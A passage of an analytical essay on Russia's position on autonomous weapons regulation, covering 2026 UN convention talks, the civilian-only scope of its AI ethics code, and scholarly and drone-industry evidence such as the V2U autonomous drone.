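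Russia argues largely that existing law is sufficient. In its view, the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions cover every weapon and bind humans, not machines, so what matters is that states comply in good faith. The ICRC accepts that the law already restricts autonomous weapons, but replies that "it does not provide all the answers". It is concerned that the user of such a weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. A commander has to weigh the expected harm to civilians before an attack, and it is not obvious how anyone could do this without knowing where or when the weapon will strike. Russia's papers explain this only by pointing to limits that they leave optional.

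Russia also says that AI makes weapons more accurate and lowers the risk to civilians. The ICRC answers that the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts have brought widespread and indiscriminate devastation instead of better outcomes for civilians. Neither offers data that isolates the effect of autonomy. The ICRC's observation doesn't refute Russia's claim about accuracy, because a precise weapon can still cause devastation if commanders choose their targets badly. But it does show that accuracy doesn't guarantee better outcomes for civilians.

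Russia also says that AI technologies are neutral and that states should discuss how armies apply them, not the technologies themselves. The ICRC says that it doesn't aim to ban all autonomous weapons, and its proposed restrictions concern use, so Russia's argument is a weaker reply to the ICRC than it would be to a ban on military AI as such. The ICRC cites the convention's protocol on blinding laser weapons, which banned one kind of weapon before its use became widespread but didn't ban lasers themselves.

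The objection about subjective standards is stronger. Russia asks who would decide whether a state's use of AI was "responsible", and by what criteria. It is criticising a series of international summits on responsible military AI, which it accuses of preparing standards in a narrow circle and then presenting them to everyone else for adoption. Rules written that way could well favour the states that wrote them.

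The objection is weaker against a treaty, because states would negotiate its terms and could define them. Austria argued at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that states need legal clarity, and warned that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, automatic transcript). Russia's preference for letting each state choose its forms of control would produce that variety. Russia itself asked in June for "a unified and clear understanding" of how existing law applies to military AI, which is hard to reconcile with that preference.

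Many states want binding rules. On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with China among the 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's parties to move to negotiations on an instrument. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, the five states that voted against were Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

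A protocol binds only the states that join it, so a treaty without Russia, the United States and China would leave many of the most capable armies outside its rules. In a paper of 4 November, the United States said it preferred a non-binding text because states could put it into practice at once and revise it as technology changed. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The United States therefore shares Russia's opposition to a treaty, even though Russia describes the West as the side trying to impose rules.

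### What states decided in November 2026

The expert group's previous mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group finished that work on 4 September 2026, when it adopted a report by consensus, with Russia's agreement.

According to 日本時事新聞, the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage targets without operator intervention. This description excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and the timing. The drone in the earlier example would not count as such a weapon if the officer had chosen one tank and when to hit it. The report says that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, and that states should keep these weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, duration and area, and be able to deactivate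 them where feasible. It says states should also guard against biased data and operators' tendency to trust machines too readily.

Much of this is close to what Russia had already proposed. The group's chair told the September meeting that the risk-reduction measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. Russia thus accepted a requirement close to explainability, a term it had rejected three months earlier.

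The consensus report left out language that supporters of a treaty wanted. At a consultation in January, some participants had already complained that the draft lacked agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to *CCW Report*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Austria said in September that a few delegations, which it didn't name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The ICRC noted that the group had failed to agree on any specific bans and had only confirmed general principles. Russia welcomed the report at the same meeting, said that its position on regulation "remains unchanged" and asked for a new mandate for the group.

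The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states wanted the group to negotiate a protocol and present a draft in 2027. The United States proposed a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The report says that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome, and that its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

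The parties reached agreement after four in the morning on 21 November. The expert group will continue until 2028 and will write an instrument instead of a list of elements, again without prejudging its nature. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, explained in The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the parties settled on the word "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate". The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and its 2028 report will recommend whether the text should become a binding protocol.

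Russia got most of what it asked for, including a new mandate for the group it prefers and no commitment to a treaty. But it also agreed to the drafting of an instrument on weapons that it thinks need no new rules. The group's recommendation requires consensus, so Russia, the United States or any other party can block a binding protocol in 2028. Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to consider a separate process outside the convention.

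## What commentators concluded from the separation

*High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (Zysk, 2023), a study of Russian defence AI written for a research group at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, notes that the code's recommendations are for the civilian sector only. Zysk drew the most direct conclusion from this restriction: ethical limits will probably have little effect on Russia's AI development as long as the present regime lasts.

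The clause alone can't support that verdict. It shows that this code sets no limit on military AI, but limits could exist elsewhere, such as in humanitarian law, the classified 2022 concept or orders to particular units. Removing the clause wouldn't change the verdict much, because the code has no penalties. An arms maker could sign a version that covered weapons and carry on as before.

In the rest of her study, Zysk gives better reasons for the same verdict, using evidence of what Russian leaders want that doesn't depend on the code. She reports that Russia has systematically opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons, partly because restrictions could slow its AI development and leave it behind. Russian leaders hope AI will narrow the gap with Western armed forces and fear that adversaries will get ahead, so they consider developing it necessary. Russia also claims that autonomous weapons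 would reduce strikes on civilians, but Zysk finds this "shallow" because Russian forces have systematically targeted civilians in Ukraine.

Zysk is highly uncertain whether Russia can adopt military AI widely in the short or medium term, because of corruption, bureaucracy, sanctions and the emigration of specialists. On her account, shortages of money and skills are more likely than ethics to slow adoption.

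### Signs of an ethical debate in Russia

Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, is more cautious. Her paper, published in January 2022, about three months after the signing, mentions the code but not the clause excluding military AI. She considers the code an example of top-down policy because the idea came from Putin. If she is right, the companies that signed it had little power to decide whether the armed forces would have ethical rules, since that decision would also have come from the top.

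Nadibaidze's main finding about military AI is that Russian officials contradicted each other. Diplomats at the UN said that lethal autonomous weapons didn't exist yet, but in 2021 Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu said that Russia had begun producing robots that could fight on their own. She takes this as a sign that Russian politicians, diplomats and officers were still debating autonomy, and warns that it "might be too simplistic" to conclude that Russia has no ethical debate.

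The contradiction is weak evidence for a debate, though, because it would also have arisen if officials were telling each audience what suited them. Shoigu may also have exaggerated, since Nadibaidze notes that operators still remotely controlled the unmanned vehicles in service.

The statements Nadibaidze collected are better evidence. Sergei Abramov, a director at the state arms conglomerate Rostec, said anyone who switches a weapon to full autonomy must be 100% certain the target is right. Vitaly Davydov of the Advanced Research Foundation, a state body that supports new military technology, wanted combat robots to spare soldiers' lives but said humans would always have to set the robots' tasks and control their actions. Nadibaidze also mentions the memory of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a satellite warning to be a false alarm, as a reason Russians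 don't fully trust machines with important decisions.

But Nadibaidze found some defence officials in this debate arguing for more autonomy on humanitarian grounds, saying it would protect soldiers and relieve them of moral and psychological burdens. Her warning doesn't refute Zysk's prediction, because a country can debate the ethics of a weapon and still build it.

In December 2020, ten months before the code was signed, Defense One's *Putin Urges AI Limits* pointed out a mismatch between Russia's words and its policy. Putin had called on states to restrict the use of AI for the benefit of humanity in a speech to the UN that September, but Russia argued that it was too early to regulate autonomous weapons. Given its date, the article can't be a comment on the code's exclusion of military AI.

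Defense One said that people might be wrong to believe Russia had no ethical framework for AI. It cited the government's August 2020 framework, which included a ban on AI systems harming people on their own initiative. But it warned that publishing principles is very different from abiding by them. When the US Department of Defense issued its AI principles, the defense secretary also started work on implementation and training. Defense One said that it remained to be seen what Russia would do to back up its statements, and that it was perhaps too early to judge Russian AI ethics.

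*Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023) described the discussion inside the defence ministry without mentioning the code. Officials held that the human commander always makes the final decision and that AI should help by gathering and processing information faster. Some doubted that AI could copy a commander's thinking at all. They argued that a neural network learns only from expert knowledge and official manuals, so it would miss the risky, inventive solutions that people find under stress.

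Bendett calls this an ethical dilemma, but these researchers mostly feared that a machine would command badly, not that letting it command would be wrong. That objection weakens as machines improve, and Bendett also cites Russian experts who think their military intends to move fully from human to machine decisions.

Bendett reports that in March 2023 the ministry released a public document that "enshrines human control over many aspects" of military AI. This is the best evidence in the debate that Russia has some military limits outside the code, and it shows that the ministry hasn't kept everything on the subject secret. But Bendett doesn't give the document's title or say which aspects it covers, and "many" leaves room for exceptions, which could include the choice of targets.

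### Research ties between civilian and military AI

The clause treats civilian and military AI as separate, but Russian research policy tries to bring them together. Zysk describes a state-led system that deliberately draws on the civilian sector's resources, talent and experience. Citing Zvezda, the defence ministry's media group, she reports that as of 2022 more than 150 companies, research bodies and educational organisations were working on AI for weapons and combat in joint military-civilian networks. She also reports that the ministry's research network deals with more than 1,200 entities in 25 regions. Vasily Yelistratov, who headed the ministry's AI department, said that the ministry adapts civilian technology for the army and that the army passes technology back to the civilian sector.

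The figure of 150 comes from the ministry's own media, which have an interest in making the effort look large. Nadibaidze describes the 1,200 as organisations with agreements on innovation in general, including industrial parks and engineering centres, so the figure isn't a count of AI partners. She also judged in early 2022 that cooperation with industry on dual-use technologies was "under-developed", so many of the agreements may have produced little. Yelistratov's account doesn't depend on these numbers, however. If technology passes both ways, a developer can follow the code in all its civilian work and still supply something that ends up in a weapon.

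There is less evidence about particular signatories. Two of them, the Kurchatov Institute and Rosatom, have documented ties to ERA, the defence ministry's technology centre in Anapa. Zysk names the Kurchatov Institute and Dedal, a Rosatom research and production complex, among ERA's civilian partners. ERA's deputy head said that almost all of its research involves AI, but Zysk doesn't specify whether the two signatories' work with ERA does.

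She also includes the AI Alliance in her chapter on how Russia organises defence AI. This shows that she considers the Alliance's members important to Russian AI, but not that they make weapons. She quotes the Alliance's aim as promoting AI for education, research and practical applications, and mentions no military contract in describing it.

T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025) describes a "full-scale militarization" of Russia's AI sector and argues that "sovereign AI", the official term for AI that doesn't depend on foreign technology, puts military uses first. Even if this is true of the sector, it isn't evidence about each of the code's signatories, which include universities, a property platform and companies from more than twenty other countries.

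### Evidence from the drone industry

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens to civilian AI in wartime. CSIS, a Washington research organisation, published it in April 2026. Bondar used Russian policy documents, official statements, more than 150 Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian military personnel and foreign experts on the Russian armed forces, but no classified material. Much of her technical evidence comes from Ukraine, which examines captured drones closely but also has an interest in how other countries see those drones.

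She found that Russian strategies mostly present AI and drones in civilian or dual-use terms. Because Russia has moved to a wartime economy, she considers it highly likely that progress in these areas turns directly into military capability. She makes a similar point about a 2025 BRICS statement on AI governance. Its guidelines cover only non-military uses, but she argues that shared civilian tools and computing networks can still help Russia's defence sector.

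In her case studies, the companies that integrated AI most successfully sold to both civilian and military customers, which gave them more data and more chances to test their software. Her main example is ZALA Aero, a drone maker with links to the Kalashnikov arms group. ZALA's civilian drones run software called IRRA, which analyses video in flight and marks anything unusual, such as overheating equipment or the edge of a flood. The company also makes the Lancet, an attack drone that can circle before it strikes. A Lancet operator said in an interview that an AI feature called "Ira" takes over during the final approach.

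Bondar infers that the Lancet uses the same software as the civilian drones. This is plausible, but it rests largely on the shared name, and a company can give two products the same name. If she is right, IRRA is a real example of what the earlier illustration described, where a developer sold a navigation model to both a courier firm and an army. If the clause is read use by use, the code's recommendations would cover the inspection flights but not the strikes.

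Civilian engineers and volunteers designed the Molniya, a cheap attack drone, in garages, and the state then paid for mass production. Its machine vision keeps it on course towards a target the operator has already chosen, even if jamming cuts the signal. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025 alone. Extending the code to weapons would probably have made little difference to the Molniya, because informal groups like these are unlikely to apply to a commission and appoint an ethics officer.

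Bondar's most serious finding is that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous system, the V2U drone, and has continued to develop it despite civilian casualties. The V2U searches for and selects targets by itself. Ukrainian specialists found a powerful AI processor and image-recognition software on board. The drones that Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other link through which an operator could have controlled them.

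Bondar also cites an incident from May 2025, in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. This is weaker evidence than the missing modems, because the drones Ukraine intercepted in June and July still had modems, so an operator may have played some part in the May attack. But Bondar doesn't accept every claim of autonomy. When ZALA credited a Lancet with hitting a fast-moving naval drone, she reported that Ukrainian specialists thought an operator had probably steered it to the end.

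If she is right about the V2U, Zysk's prediction has held up well. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the assurances Bendett reported, unless the ministry counts the decision to launch the drone as the commander's final decision.

Bondar comes closest to a general verdict on the separation in discussing the AI bill of March 2026, which expressly exempted defence and security. She calls the result "a bifurcated system" that combines tight civilian oversight with "opaque, unconstrained military development". She was describing a draft that legislators later narrowed to large foundation models. "Unconstrained" is harder to defend than "opaque", because military development exempted from this bill could still be subject to other limits.

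She also reports that in February 2026 Putin set up a presidential commission on AI, whose members include the defence minister, the director of the FSB security service and representatives of technology companies such as Yandex. The commission links Yandex, one of the code's first signatories, to defence and security officials on policy, but doesn't show that the company works on weapons.

### Russian scholars on ethics as competition

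Some Russian scholars treat AI ethics as a field in which states compete for influence. In *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*, Pomozova and Litvak (2025) observe that American, European, Chinese and Russian documents contain very similar principles, but the shared wording often hides different aims. They expect the leading states to set ethical standards that suit their own interests and not to bother with voluntary restrictions. They suggest that Russia could form "ethical coalitions" with countries that have similar values. This view fits the way Russia has promoted its code abroad.

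They call the ethical regulation of AI in Russia, their own country, "unimpressive so far" and more reactive than proactive. They cite the national AI strategy, not the code, as the basis of Russia's approach, and they don't discuss the clause. They quote the strategy's statement that the spread of ethical norms "should not hinder the pace of development and implementation of AI solutions". This supports Zysk's verdict better than the clause does, because it explicitly puts development ahead of ethics.

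Pomozova and Litvak also argue that as long as nobody can explain how AI systems reach their results, nobody can guarantee that the systems will obey their military commanders. Armies therefore have a practical reason to want explainability, the term that Russia tried to keep out of the UN talks in 2026.

Ignatyev (2022), in *AI Ethics in Focus on Interdisciplinary Research and Development of National Approaches*, also wants Russia to promote its national approach internationally. He wrote the paper at the AI centre of MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university. He cites the philosopher Mario Bunge's principle that engineers are morally responsible for everything they design, though he is discussing technology in general, not weapons. Under that principle, an engineer would be equally responsible whether the customer was a hospital or an army, so a code of ethics for engineers would have no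 obvious reason to leave out military work.

### Proposals for military rules

Senior Russian officials have occasionally called for limits on military AI. In April 2019, Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of the Security Council, urged the international community to draw up a comprehensive regulatory framework "as quickly as possible". This was not a proposal for a code of ethics for Russia's own forces.

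The defence ministry's early plans for AI were mainly about capability. A conference it held in March 2018 with the education ministry and the Russian Academy of Sciences produced ten recommendations. Zysk lists eight of them, including a training system for specialists, an AI laboratory and war games to study how AI changes military operations. None of the eight deals with ethics or limits on use.

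The March 2023 document that Bendett mentions is closer to a set of military principles. Abramov's remark about certainty would be a stricter rule if the ministry adopted it. An operator would have to be certain of the target before switching on full autonomy, so they couldn't send out a drone to find its own targets. The V2U, as Bondar describes it, would break that rule whenever it searched for its own targets.
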